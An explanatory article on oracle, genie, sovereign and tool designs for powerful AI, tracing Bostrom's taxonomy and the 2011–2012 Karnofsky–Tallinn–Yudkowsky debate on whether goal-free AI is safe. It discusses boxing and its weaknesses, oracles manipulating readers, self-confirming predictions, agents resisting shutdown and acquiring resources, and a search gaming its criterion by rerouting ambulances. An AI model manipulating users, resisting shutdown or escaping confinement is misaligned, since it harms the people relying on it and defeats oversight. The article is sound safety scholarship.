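# Oracle, genie, sovereign and tool AI in alignment courses since 2012

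## What are oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools in AI safety?

Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools are four designs for a very capable AI system. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out one command, then waits for the next. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world without waiting for commands. A tool works out options and displays them for a person to use, and is not designed to pursue a goal of its own. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the four in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on how people might keep control of a superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at nearly every kind of thinking. All four names predate the book. "Tool AI" came from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who proposed it in 2012 as a safer alternative to AI that acts by itself.

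### One request, four systems

Suppose a mayor wants fewer traffic deaths in her city and has one of these systems to hand.

The tool is the most like ordinary software. Her engineers load crash records and street maps, and the program scores thousands of possible changes, such as a roundabout or a lower speed limit, by predicted deaths and cost. It then shows a ranked list. Nothing happens until somebody picks a change from the list, and the program does not try to get any particular one picked.

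With an oracle, the mayor has to ask which changes would save the most lives for a given budget. The oracle answers and does nothing more. To the mayor, this may look just like the tool. Any difference is inside the machine, because an oracle may well have a goal, such as giving answers that score as accurate, and may choose its words to serve that goal.

A genie takes "reduce traffic deaths in this city" as an order. It retimes the signals, hires contractors to rebuild the worst crossings, reports back and waits for the next order. The outcome depends heavily on how it interprets the order, because confining residents to their homes would also reduce traffic deaths.

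A sovereign with a broad charge, such as looking after the city's residents, can work on road deaths without a specific order. It continues for as long as it judges them worth the effort, then turns to air quality or housing. A sovereign need not be as grand as the name suggests. Katja Grace (2014) pointed out in *Superintelligence 15*, her notes for a weekly online reading group on Bostrom's book, that an AI system working independently in an office would count as a sovereign, and that any of her readers would too if they were artificial.

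### Agents, goals and boxes

An agent, in this literature, is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. Theorists usually describe its preferences with a utility function, a rule U that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For each action *a* the agent weights the value of each outcome *o* by its probability given that action, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total:

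best action = the *a* that maximises Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

If U counts only traffic deaths, emptying the city scores very well, because U has no term for people who lose their homes.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate goals. Bostrom lists five: preserving themselves, keeping their current goals, thinking better, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. An agent designed to reduce traffic deaths can't do so once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even without fear or malice. A harmless-sounding goal therefore doesn't guarantee safety, which is why the idea of a capable system with no goals is so appealing.

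Boxing means restricting the channels through which an AI system can affect the world, for instance by cutting its network connection and leaving only a text screen. Bostrom classes it as a "capability control" method, meaning one that limits what a system can do. His other category, "motivation selection", covers attempts to shape the system's goals. One example is domesticity, which means giving the system modest goals so that it has little reason to do anything large.

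### How Bostrom weighs oracles, genies and sovereigns

Oracles are the easiest type to control. An oracle only has to print answers, so its builders can box it fully by removing its other channels, with little loss of function. Domesticity also applies fully, because answering a question with a fixed amount of computing power is about as modest as a goal can be. An oracle also needs to understand less about what people want, since the mayor's question has a true answer whether or not the oracle understands why anyone cares about pedestrians.

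Bostrom describes several kinds of oracle. Some cover a single domain, such as a pocket calculator, which is already superhuman at arithmetic. Others can reply only with yes, no or a probability, so their designers don't need a way to rank the many true answers to an open-ended question by how informative or apt they are. Another kind predicts what its answer would lead to and withholds it if the result looks disastrous. An oracle that could handle any question in ordinary language is much harder to build than a calculator, and people who could build a good one could probably build a generally capable AI system of any kind.

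Bostrom thinks an oracle could still be useful even if its goals have come out wrong and it picks answers for their effect on the reader. Its operators could ask only questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding the prime factors of a very large number may take enormous work, but multiplying them together confirms the answer. The traffic forecast is harder to check, because the straightforward way is to rebuild the crossings and count the deaths. For such questions, he suggests asking several oracles and comparing their replies, which he regards as weak verification. Oracles that share a flaw or a motive may agree with one another and still be wrong.

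Even a perfectly truthful oracle would be dangerous, because it would give great power to whoever is allowed to question it. That power might be enough for what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate the world. The oracle would also do little to protect its operators from their own foolishness.

Boxing works only partly for a genie, for example when its builders can confine its activity to one place. If they restrict it so much that it can only produce plans for people to carry out, they have an oracle. A genie also has to understand much more than an oracle, because one that follows orders literally is dangerous. A useful genie works out what the person giving the order meant. Versions differ in how much they prioritize the intention behind an order over its wording. Some work in only one domain, and some refuse commands that would have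 disastrous consequences. A genie can also offer a preview, describing the likely outcome and waiting for approval, or carry out a large change in stages with a review after each.

Boxing and most other capability controls cannot be used on a sovereign. Domesticity is mostly unhelpful too, because the sovereign's mandate is so ambitious. Safety then depends on the system's goals, which its makers need to get right on the first try. A sovereign also has some advantages that the other types lack. Once it is running, its operator cannot easily hijack it, and its design might include some protection against foolish use. Its makers could also bind it to arrangements chosen behind a "veil of ignorance", where the people agreeing on the rules do not know whom the rules will favour.

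| | Oracle | Genie | Sovereign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Applies fully | Applies in part | Does not apply |
| Domesticity (modest aims) | Applies fully | Applies in part | Mostly does not apply |
| Grasp of human wishes it needs | Least | More | Most, and on the first try |
| Checks open to people | Easily verified questions; several oracles | Preview; review in stages | Possibly a preview that the sponsors ratify |
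| Who gains power | The operator | The operator | The sponsor, who cannot easily redirect it later |

Bostrom thinks genies and sovereigns differ little, even though only a genie comes back for orders. The preview does not separate them, because a sovereign could also describe its plans and wait for its sponsors to approve. A genie that is safe to command has to behave like a superb butler, who knows what the household wants and does it without detailed instructions. That takes most of the understanding of human wishes that a sovereign would need. In the traffic example, the mayor's command to "reduce traffic deaths" has no natural end, so a genie could spend decades carrying it out, acting much like a sovereign all that time.

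The value of the preview is also open to doubt. Grace observed that the future is too large and complicated to describe fully in a short conversation, so the genie has to choose what to mention. It will mention a detail that ruins the outcome only if it already suspects that people would object, and a genie that does not know where it is wrong about human values has no reason to suspect this. On her account, a preview helps when the system knows of a feature that might bother people but is unsure whether it does. She added that a daily check-in with a human would probably cause little delay, but requiring approval for every decision could slow a system so much that it lost out to unsupervised rivals.

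Bostrom does not think the types differ in what they could ultimately achieve. An oracle could design a genie, and a genie could follow a command to answer questions like an oracle or to run things indefinitely like a sovereign. He treats the types as different approaches to control. An oracle seems safer than a sovereign because both families of control method apply to it, but its operator may be corrupt or unwise. A genie is a compromise that may combine the drawbacks of both. He suspects that the safety of tools is an illusion, because software powerful enough to replace a superintelligent agent might run internal searches that behave like one. He does not rank the types by safety, since the safest could depend on the circumstances in which people deploy it, and he leaves that question to further research.

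Grace proposed two scales for comparing the four kinds of system. Goal-directedness is how well a system's behaviour can be explained as pursuing some outcome, and oversight is how much of a continuing say people have in what it does. She took the two to be rough substitutes, since people have to direct a machine more when it directs itself less. Tools are low in goal-directedness and usually high in oversight, though she could imagine exceptions, such as a program that reads scientific papers all day and writes popular books without trying to bring anything about. The word "oracle" covers both a question-answerer with no goals, which is a kind of tool, and one with goals, which is a very constrained genie. People who disagree about whether oracles are safe often have different kinds in mind.

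### "Oracle AI" before 2012

The idea was already familiar on mailing lists and forums. The LessWrong wiki entry *Oracle AI*, by pedrochaves, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala, credits Bostrom with the name. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Oracle AI*, by Pablo, says he "apparently" proposed the idea. A December 2005 exchange on SL4, a mailing list for discussing advanced AI, fits that attribution. Michael Wilson, a member of the list, had called the oracle Bostrom's preferred option, and Bostrom (2005) replied in *Re: Passive AI* that "preferred" might be too strong, as he had no settled opinion.

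In that message, Bostrom suggested that an oracle's goal of answering questions would be easier to specify than the goal in the rival proposal at the time. That proposal, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, was to have an AI system remake the world according to humanity's "extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Bostrom's example of an oracle's goal was roughly to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using specified circuits and sources of information, and print it on ten pages. The designers would still need rules against crude disasters, such as the system converting the universe into computing hardware to improve its answer. If they managed that, they could ask for cancer drugs, or for advice on how to build more ambitious AI safely.

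Wilson objected that asking an oracle for any plan of action lets it reshape the world through the person who asked. He also thought it hopelessly naive to make such a system generally available. Bostrom agreed that somebody would have to limit who could ask it questions, but replied that every approach faces the problem of who controls the first powerful system. He thought unwise people might ask an oracle dangerous questions, but presumed they would build something worse if they didn't have one.

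In the LessWrong essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008), a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, argued that an oracle needs goals to decide how to think. He wrote that people who reinvent the oracle tend to assume that a machine that just answers questions needs none. But it has to choose which information to gather, which lines of reasoning to follow, which of many possible outputs to give and, if it is to become very intelligent, how to improve its own code. Humans overlook this because telling someone the time does not feel like wanting anything, even though the brain uses a lot of goal-like machinery to produce the answer.

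Yudkowsky also doubted that confining the AI to a box would make it safe. Even if the walls held, the people outside can be persuaded, and he cited his AI-Box Experiment, a role-play in which one person plays the confined AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. The designers also could not simply tell the system to have no effect on the world beyond its answers. Even a spinning hard drive exerts a minute gravitational pull on its surroundings, so under a rule that assigns infinite negative utility to any outside effect, every action is equally bad and the system's behaviour is undefined. The designers would have to specify which effects count, which was the hard problem the oracle was supposed to avoid. Yudkowsky did not rule out building an oracle. In the comments he wrote that he reconsidered the idea every year or so to see how much safety it would add, because Bostrom thought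 it might matter. Another commenter guessed that a machine for forecasting its next sensory input would come well before one that answered questions.

The argument about goals is strong against an oracle that must plan its own inquiries and rewrite its own code. Yudkowsky assumed that a powerful oracle would have to do both, and his essay offers no evidence about systems that acquire their abilities in other ways.

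LessWrong users continued to post threads about oracles through 2011 and early 2012, including "Is it possible to build a safe oracle AI?" and "Yet another safe oracle AI proposal". In May 2011 Karnofsky raised the idea with Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to the Singularity Institute, in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published. He said that if a computer can calculate how the world would respond to different actions, its designers can have it report the results instead of acting on them, "what some call 'Oracle AI'". He saw no reason why this would be infeasible.

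*Thinking inside the box*, by the Oxford researchers Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), was the first long academic treatment of oracle AI. They started from the premise that machines could exceed human intelligence, and that making a superintelligence safe in general had proved much harder than expected. They therefore considered a system that acts only by answering questions, and examined the methods for controlling it one by one. Their main worries were that an oracle with its own goals could use its answers to manipulate readers, that a reliable oracle would give great power to whoever controlled the questions, and that physical confinement is weak because people must still talk to the system for it to be useful. They judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI system but would still be dangerous. In a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle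 AI*, Armstrong (2013) contrasted oracles with "genies" and "sovereign AI", both of which he called obviously dangerous. Most of Bostrom's later vocabulary was therefore in place a year before his book.

### Dates from 2011 onwards

- **May 2011:** Karnofsky raises oracle AI with Tallinn.
- **March 2012:** Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute posts "A taxonomy of oracle AIs" on LessWrong.
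- **May–June 2012:** Karnofsky proposes tool AI, and Yudkowsky replies.
- **2012:** Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom publish their paper on controlling an oracle.
- **2014:** Bostrom's book appears, and in December Grace's reading group reaches the chapter on the four types.
- **November 2017:** Armstrong (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, returns to the subject with a co-author.
- **2021:** AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course begun by Effective Altruism Cambridge, runs with a curriculum by the researcher Richard Ngo.
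- **September 2022:** An essay on LessWrong describes language models as simulators, systems that produce characters in text.
- **February 2025:** The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without goals of its own.

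## What was the 2012 dispute over tool AI about?

The dispute was about whether people could build a very capable AI system like a route planner, which works out a plan and shows it to somebody. Karnofsky thought they could, and that the result would be much safer than an agent. Yudkowsky thought the hard and dangerous parts of the work would be nearly the same for both. They argued in public in 2012, but Karnofsky had developed most of his case a year earlier, in a long exchange with Jaan Tallinn.

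### The call and the emails of 2011

Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by telephone on 10 May 2011, joined by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky wanted to know whether the Singularity Institute's work was useful. The institute hoped to make AI "Friendly", meaning that a system powerful enough to reshape the world would have a utility function that fits what people want. Karnofsky suggested that a computer that only reported its forecasts would make much of that work unnecessary. Tallinn replied that the calculation itself could do harm, for example if the system turned the planet into computing hardware to find or test an answer.

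Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) continued the discussion by email for six weeks and agreed to publish the correspondence. In it, Karnofsky compared forecasting with arithmetic. Computers overtook people at arithmetic almost overnight, without rewriting their own code. Engineers took a procedure that people already understood and ran it on faster, more reliable hardware. He thought researchers could do the same with prediction if they ever understood how people turn data into predictions. Tallinn thanked him for a scenario he "hadn't even considered".

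A day later Tallinn objected that such a machine would be unstable, because anybody could attach a small "master" program with a goal. He imagined one that would repeatedly query the predictor for which packets of data to send across the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the predictor would be enormously dangerous, since it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about somebody attaching a runaway program. Both men thought the machine would be dangerous, but they disagreed about where the danger came from, and so about whether research on Friendly AI would do anything to reduce it.

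### How the program works

On 18 May Karnofsky wrote out the program he had in mind, which he called the "Google Maps AGI". AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, meaning software that can handle intellectual tasks of every kind and not just one. The program has four steps:

1. Turn the user's request into a scoring rule, U.
2. For each action *a* on a fixed list, forecast the outcome from a fixed set of data, D.
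3. Score the forecast with U, and keep the action if it beats the best one so far.
4. Report the action with the highest score.

The program reports the action *a* that maximises U(predict(*a*, D)). An agent chooses by nearly the same rule, but it takes the action instead of reporting it, and it averages over possible outcomes instead of using a single predicted one.

Suppose a driver going to the airport wants to avoid delay and tolls. She scores each route by starting at 100 and subtracting one point for each minute and two points for each dollar in tolls.

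| Route | Predicted time | Toll | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 30 minutes | $6 | 100 − 30 − 12 = 58 |
| Ring road | 38 minutes | none | 100 − 38 = 62 |
| Town centre | 45 minutes | none | 100 − 45 = 55 |

The program reports the ring road. In Karnofsky's version, the report also breaks the plan into parts and shows the predictions behind it, so the driver can see that the motorway would save her eight minutes. If she is late, she can lower the toll penalty to one point per dollar, and the motorway then scores highest, at 64.

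If the same program runs in a self-driving car, with "report" changed to "execute", its predictions, scores and winning route stay the same, and so do its mistakes. If a bridge on the ring road closed this morning and the data are from last night, both versions pick the ring road. A driver who heard about the bridge on the radio can ignore a report, but the self-driving car sets off on the route it picked. The change therefore affects who can stop a bad plan, and when. A driver who always accepts the top route without looking has already given up most of the protection a report offers.

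Changing the word alone does not give a machine a lasting aim. The car drives to the airport and waits for its next instruction, which makes it a genie. To turn it into a sovereign, somebody would have to add a loop that reads new data, chooses an action, executes it and starts again, using a scoring rule that no user resets.

### Tallinn's questions

Karnofsky asked which part of the program worried Tallinn, who answered on 25 May that it was the prediction function. Tallinn also asked whether it would be "rather trivial" to convert the program into a genie or a sovereign, categories he took from Bostrom's forthcoming book, by adding such a loop.

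"Probably though not definitely," Karnofsky replied. His reservation was that a loop that could only send data might achieve less than a healthy person with plenty of money. This was still a large concession. If a few lines of code separate the tool from the agent, the system stays a tool only if its owners choose not to add them, however safely the rest of the program is designed. In response, Karnofsky said he thought a greedy owner would ask for superweapons and keep control of them, and would not want to let the machine loose.

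Tallinn also asked whether the obvious way to make the program more powerful was to ask it how to improve its own code. Karnofsky said "maybe". He argued that evolution had shaped human prediction by trial and error over millions of years, and that a brilliant machine without that experience might still not know which changes would make it better at predicting in general. Tallinn was not convinced, because evolution had selected for the survival of genes under heavy constraints. He expected the first AGI to find many easy improvements that evolution had missed. He had also suggested that a developer with no concern for safety would see such improvements as the easiest gain. Karnofsky answered "Probably not," because he would want superweapons and medical advances first.

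Tallinn also asked about rivalry. If several groups each had such a machine, each would be under pressure to reduce its machine's idle time, including time spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky accepted this but did not think the pressure mattered much, because the first reckless owner to switch one on would probably win anyway. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which later renewed the case against relying on tools, traces the idea of tool AI to this exchange.

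The prediction function remained the main problem. In an earlier email Tallinn had asked what an oracle would do with a very hard question, such as the unsolved problem of whether P equals NP, and what would stop it from doing damage while looking for an answer. In June he wrote that, because they had defined the machine as generally intelligent, the prediction function was effectively "a rug" with all the potential issues swept under it. Karnofsky did not see why. To compare courses of action, a computer has to estimate what each would lead to without doing any of them, and people manage this in their heads. He pictured a formula that takes data and an action and returns a forecast.

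Karnofsky is clearly right about the three routes. A formula that turns traffic counts into minutes can run to completion without changing anything on the road. But an unsolved question calls for research, which involves deciding which ideas to pursue, what to compute next and when to stop. Those decisions would all be made in step 2, so the word "report" in step 4 would not affect them. Tallinn had found a gap in the program, but he had not shown that whatever filled it would be dangerous.

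Near the end, Tallinn summed up what he thought Karnofsky had to believe, which was that the first AGI would almost certainly be a tool AI, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another type of AGI. Tallinn put the probability of all three being true at less than 10%, and probably less than 1% after taking other evidence into account. Karnofsky said the summary was not exactly his position but might be close enough. He thought their remaining disagreement was mostly about philosophy and guesses about how people would behave, and very little about computer science.

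### Objection 2

In May 2012, Karnofsky explained on LessWrong, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, why GiveWell did not recommend the institute to donors. He had three objections to its case. One was that an AGI with a supposedly Friendly utility function would still be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. Another was that the institute's work mattered only in a very specific version of the future. The objection about tool AI, his second, was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

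He started with the example of Google Maps, which plans routes much better than he does. It compares possible routes, scores them on factors such as distance and traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the result can change the settings or ignore it. You could describe its behaviour with a utility function, as you could any behaviour, but the software as a whole doesn't act to maximise any single quantity, so nothing leads it to trick anyone.

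Karnofsky then described the difference in terms of instructions. Both kinds of system calculate which action would maximise some parameter on the existing data, but the agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely intermediate results and other actions that scored well. Programmers can choose the summary wherever they can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, which he believed was possible in most or all modern software. His example was Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It spoke its answers on television, but it could equally have displayed its top candidates with a score beside each.

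This argument shows that choosing a plan and carrying it out are different operations, and that a program can do one without the other, however well it chooses. It assumes that a real AGI would have a boundary between the two that its programmers could find. It also assumes that the summary would come from an ordinary display routine, rather than from a further search for the words with the best effect on the reader. Yudkowsky's reply challenged the second assumption.

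Karnofsky insisted that he was not describing an oracle. In the discussions he had seen, an oracle was either an unfriendly AI trapped in a box or an AI whose carefully designed utility function left it "wishing" to answer helpfully. His tool had no wishes. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive deliberately.

Karnofsky thought tools were both safer than other forms of AGI and more likely to be built. Practically all existing software could run as a tool, and software kept becoming "intelligent", in the sense of giving better answers than a person, in surprising new areas. He also had an intuition, held without high confidence, that intelligence inherently involves considering possible actions and scoring them before performing any. His main point about safety was that a tool would allow experiments. People could look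 at its reasoning, try out a utility function and see the predicted results before giving that function to any agent. A tool might even help so much with the theory of Friendly AI that earlier work on it would become irrelevant.

Karnofsky expected three replies. The first, which some people had already given him, was that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this would inevitably produce an agent. He answered that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and become a better tool. The second was that a tool would have to gather data, which is a kind of action. He answered that it could work with the data it had and explain why it recommended collecting more. The third was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He thought that anyone so reckless would not slow down to use a theory of Friendliness either,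 so the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair answer about the value of the institute's work, but it does not make tools any more likely to prevail over agents.

It bothered him that he could find almost nothing public about the idea. The institute's overview of its position briefly mentioned question-answering AI and referred readers to the Oxford paper on oracles, which he read as assuming that an oracle was an agent in a box. Another paper that people often recommended to him defined AI from the start as a system with goals. The closest thing to a discussion was Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, but its central passage seemed vague to him on the comparison with ordinary software.

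Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read a draft of Karnofsky's post and generally agreed that its complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". He placed the tool argument in the second group, conceding only that the institute had not clearly answered it in writing. Karnofsky printed the comment at the top of his post and counted it in the institute's favour.

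### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered in June 2012, with help from Muehlhauser and the researcher Carl Shulman. He called Karnofsky's proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". It was an oracle because it affected the world through its answers, a planning oracle because the answers were plans, and non-self-modifying because it did not rewrite its own code. The name implied that Karnofsky was wrong to claim he had found something other than an oracle, and it drew attention to the planning.

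**The planner cannot check every plan.** Karnofsky's program goes through every possible action. Google Maps does not go through every possible route, and on a general problem no computer could. If a plan has 20 steps with 10 options at each, there are 10²⁰ plans, and a machine that checked a billion per second would need about 3,000 years. Real planners take shortcuts. Yudkowsky's example was A*, a standard method that estimates the remaining distance to decide which partial routes to extend. Faster variants of A* guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best, so the route they return depends partly on the details of the shortcut.

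He illustrated the difficulty with the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution, but nobody has a perfect measure of how far apart two positions are. It took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and 15 more to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. People did this by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing new code. A planner that outperformed humanity on hard problems would have to do original research of that kind, so he doubted that running a procedure copied from the brain on faster hardware would be enough.

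This argument rules out the simple loop as a description of how an AGI would work. It also means that which good plan a tool displays will depend on its search method as well as the user's wishes. Whether that is dangerous depends on the problem. In route planning, for example, the difference may be a few minutes of travel time.

Yudkowsky listed four parts of the proposal that nobody had explained how to build: understanding what the user wants, modelling the world, finding a plan and explaining it. Explaining the plan was harder than it looked. A chess computer's full explanation for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of positions. If a planning oracle recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, its users may be unable to check even that the protein will fold as predicted.

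The designers might respond by requiring plans that people can understand. But then the program has to select explanations by some criterion, and Yudkowsky thought every obvious criterion went wrong. He adapted a case from a LessWrong user called Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program replies that he will certainly die soon, and the patient, in despair, kills himself. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing and the prediction was accurate. Rewarding accuracy can therefore produce a self-confirming prediction, which comes true partly because someone announced it. If the criterion rewards good results instead, the program may give the user a false explanation that leads to them. If it rewards the user's happiness, the program may persuade people to take drugs.

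Yudkowsky argued that "describe the consequences to the user" sounds harmless only in English. A formal version would be something like choosing the message that brings the user's beliefs closest to the truth, and a program that does this selects its outputs for their effect on a person. He did not claim that any one of the failures above was certain.

The argument works only if the program chooses its explanation by predicting how the reader will react. The route planner instead prints the minutes and the toll in a fixed format, regardless of how the driver will react. A fixed format probably couldn't explain a plan as complicated as a cure for cancer, so somebody or something would have to decide what the user most needs to hear.

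Yudkowsky disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software, arguing that much of it acts without human approval. A computer reallocates memory without the user's permission, and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's input. Trading programs place orders in microseconds, and factory robots do the work themselves instead of showing a worker where to move. In his view, people think of software as making suggestions because that is the part they see, and developers keep a person involved only when that person's advice is worth the cost and delay.

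The examples refute the idea that software normally waits for approval, but not Karnofsky's narrower claim that programmers *could* have most programs display their choices instead of acting on them. A car's stability control could show its recommendation on the dashboard, but the car would have skidded by the time anyone read it. The examples therefore support Tallinn's point about the pressure to remove the human more than they support any claim about what is technically possible.

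Karnofsky had suggested that if tools were the answer, the institute's work would be irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that he would recruit almost the same team for either project, since both need a predictive model of the world and a way to find the user within it. Leaving out self-modification would remove one part of the job. He compared Karnofsky's view to supposing that someone who optimises sales for an orange company could not do it for a banana company. He also argued that deciding whether a planning oracle was safer would take specialists, because they would have to say exactly what is gained by requiring a plan to pass through a human. Yudkowsky admitted that he had thought about this question but had not got far in answering it precisely.

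This argument defends the institute even if Karnofsky is right about tools. It shows that building a safe tool would take expert work, but it gives no reason to think that an agent would be as safe as a tool after such work.

Yudkowsky replied to the complaint that tool AI had been ignored by arguing that the idea was not obvious. Many prominent people had proposed solutions to the problem of dangerous AI, he wrote, but hardly any had proposed this one. The inventor Ray Kurzweil favoured merging people with machines, and the leading AI textbook discussed the risks for three and a half pages without mentioning tools as an obvious answer. Yudkowsky wrote that tool AI might still be correct, but that it was not so obviously correct that failing to discuss it was negligent. This argument answers the accusation of neglect but doesn't show whether tools are safer.

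### Karnofsky's answer

Karnofsky thanked both men but did not change his mind. Muehlhauser had argued that the objection about the dangers of Friendly AI depended on the objection about tools, because calling a method dangerous has force only if a safer one exists. Karnofsky disagreed, saying that even if tools were no safer, there might be other methods that the institute had not considered or that future software would make possible. He was also unpersuaded by the claim that the institute existed to examine every approach to AI risk. He wrote that an organisation with such a broad mission should have to show more impressive achievements before donors trusted it.

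Karnofsky tried to meet the demand for a formal account of tool AI by turning to AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could explain its inputs and picks the outputs with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Karnofsky sketched how people might use a version of it as a tool, by asking about a plan's effects before deciding whether to follow the plan.

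Yudkowsky objected that AIXI predicts only its own inputs. It might represent the world internally as atoms, as a grid of cells or in some way no human has thought of, and its plans are just sequences of outputs, so it contains nothing ready to display to a user. He also thought that describing a plan's effects was harder than it sounded, because people who ask about effects mean the ones they care about. Suppose one plan rescues your grandmother from a burning house but destroys her music collection, and another saves both. A program that didn't account for the music's importance might describe the two plans in the same way, while one that listed every physical change would never finish.

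Karnofsky thought software developers solved this sort of problem all the time. Google Maps had limited inputs and did not think as he did, and he could not have understood a dump of its calculations, but he could get the information he needed from the map on the screen. Developers had made such programs usable by building interfaces and improving them through use, rather than by proving in advance that a program was safe. He asked why AGI should be different.

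Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that suits it. His own comparison was the winning entry in Netflix's competition for predicting film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be hard to find out why it made any particular recommendation. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good interfaces for that, and asked for real cases in which developers had tried the tool approach and failed. He acknowledged that AGI might need very different methods from ordinary software.

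Yudkowsky and Karnofsky were closer on one matter than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to be able to understand parts of any AI during its development, and expected this to account for perhaps 30% of the difficulty of his plans. Karnofsky expected this understanding to come from good engineering practice. No system of the kind they were discussing existed, so neither had evidence about one.

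### What did they mean by "tool" and "oracle"?

Readers on LessWrong complained that the two sides were using the same words for different kinds of AI. One commenter said that "oracle" had always meant an AI with the goal of answering questions, and linked to old posts as evidence. The commenter thought Karnofsky had confused an oracle with any hostile AI in a box. Another reader answered that Karnofsky had mentioned both meanings and was proposing a third kind of system, one without the goal of answering questions.

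The word "tool" was no clearer. Some readers took it to mean narrow software, such as a program that reads a patient's data and suggests a treatment. The institute's worst fears hardly apply to such a program, but it is no substitute for AGI. Others pointed to the emails with Tallinn, in which Karnofsky had said that his machine was not necessarily narrow and Tallinn had gone on to treat it as better than the best human teams at every intellectual task. The good record of route planners is much weaker evidence that such a machine would be safe. Karnofsky was using narrow programs to reassure readers about the general ones that made his argument important, and the commenters were right to press him on the gap. Yudkowsky made a similar shift in the other direction when he renamed the tool an oracle and then criticised it for choosing its words as an oracle with goals would.

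In a thread that began with the question *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, several people tried to do without the labels. They quickly settled on a simple version, in which an agent carries out its plan and a tool reports it. Viliam_Bur objected that reporting is also an act, and first gave the example of the patient here. The reply was that a tool would work out its answer separately from how to present it, and that a program would choose a self-confirming answer only if its designers had made it account for the effect of its own output, which they would have little reason to do. Somebody else doubted that this would take special design, because a general predictor learns about everything in its surroundings, including its own past answers.

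That exchange shows the technical disagreement more clearly than the main posts do. A program that predicts the route times and prints them looks like a tool from the outside, and so does one that chooses what to print by comparing what would happen after people read each possible printout. Only the second treats printing as an action to choose. *Can you be a bit more specific in your interpretation of AIXI*, another comment from the discussion, raised the same difficulty about a "Tool-AIXI", which would still need some way to turn inputs into outputs even if Karnofsky did not want to give it a utility function.

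Yudkowsky joined the thread and argued that a mathematical mistake in a powerful AI would be about as deadly whether people called the system a tool or an agent, though he did not "completely deny" that one might be safer than the other. Karnofsky had described tools as dangerous, but much less so than agents. By then the two sides disagreed about how much safer an AI would be without the "execute" step.

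### Bostrom on search

Two years later, in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom focused his discussion of tool AI on search. He argued that a powerful search for something that meets a formal criterion may find something nobody intended, even if the program has no goal and does not choose its words for their effect.

Suppose the mayor's engineers stop listing options for their traffic software and instead have it search every arrangement of signals and emergency services for the one with the fewest recorded deaths in the city. One arrangement that scores well sends ambulances to hospitals outside the city limits, where any deaths go into another city's records. The program has no preference about where people die. It found a plan that satisfies the criterion the engineers wrote. If the plan arrives as 4,000 small changes to timings and dispatch rules, the engineers may approve it without noticing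 what it does.

This holds for software that nobody built as an agent, so it weakens Karnofsky's inference from "no goals" to "no nasty surprises". The display step still gives some protection, since a plan on a screen hurts no one until people carry it out. How much protection it gives depends on whether people can recognise a bad plan, which they could when comparing three routes to the airport but might not when reviewing 4,000 changes to a city.

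Bostrom also saw a danger in the search itself. A sufficiently powerful search might plan how to search better, and could find harmful ways to do so, such as taking over more computers. This is Tallinn's worry about the planet and the computing hardware, and the harm would come before the program had displayed anything. It requires a search that can plan its own operation and act on those plans. An ordinary route planner can do neither, and Bostrom leaves open how powerful a search would have to be to do both.

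## Did later research settle whether AI without goals is safe and competitive?

Later research settled neither point, although it made both much clearer. The 2012 dispute had combined two questions, whether a system without goals would be safe and whether anyone would keep using one once agents were available. The answers can differ, since cities might replace a safe traffic adviser with an agent, or all buy an adviser that misleads them. Between 2016 and 2021, most of the published argument was about competition. The most precise work on safety dealt with the narrower problem of how to stop a forecaster from influencing the events it forecasts.

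### The cost of waiting for a person

Tallinn had already mentioned the pressure to cut the time a machine spends waiting for a human. In 2016 the independent writer Gwern Branwen turned this into a general argument using Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Under this law, speeding up one step of a process helps less and less, because the slower steps come to take up most of the remaining time.

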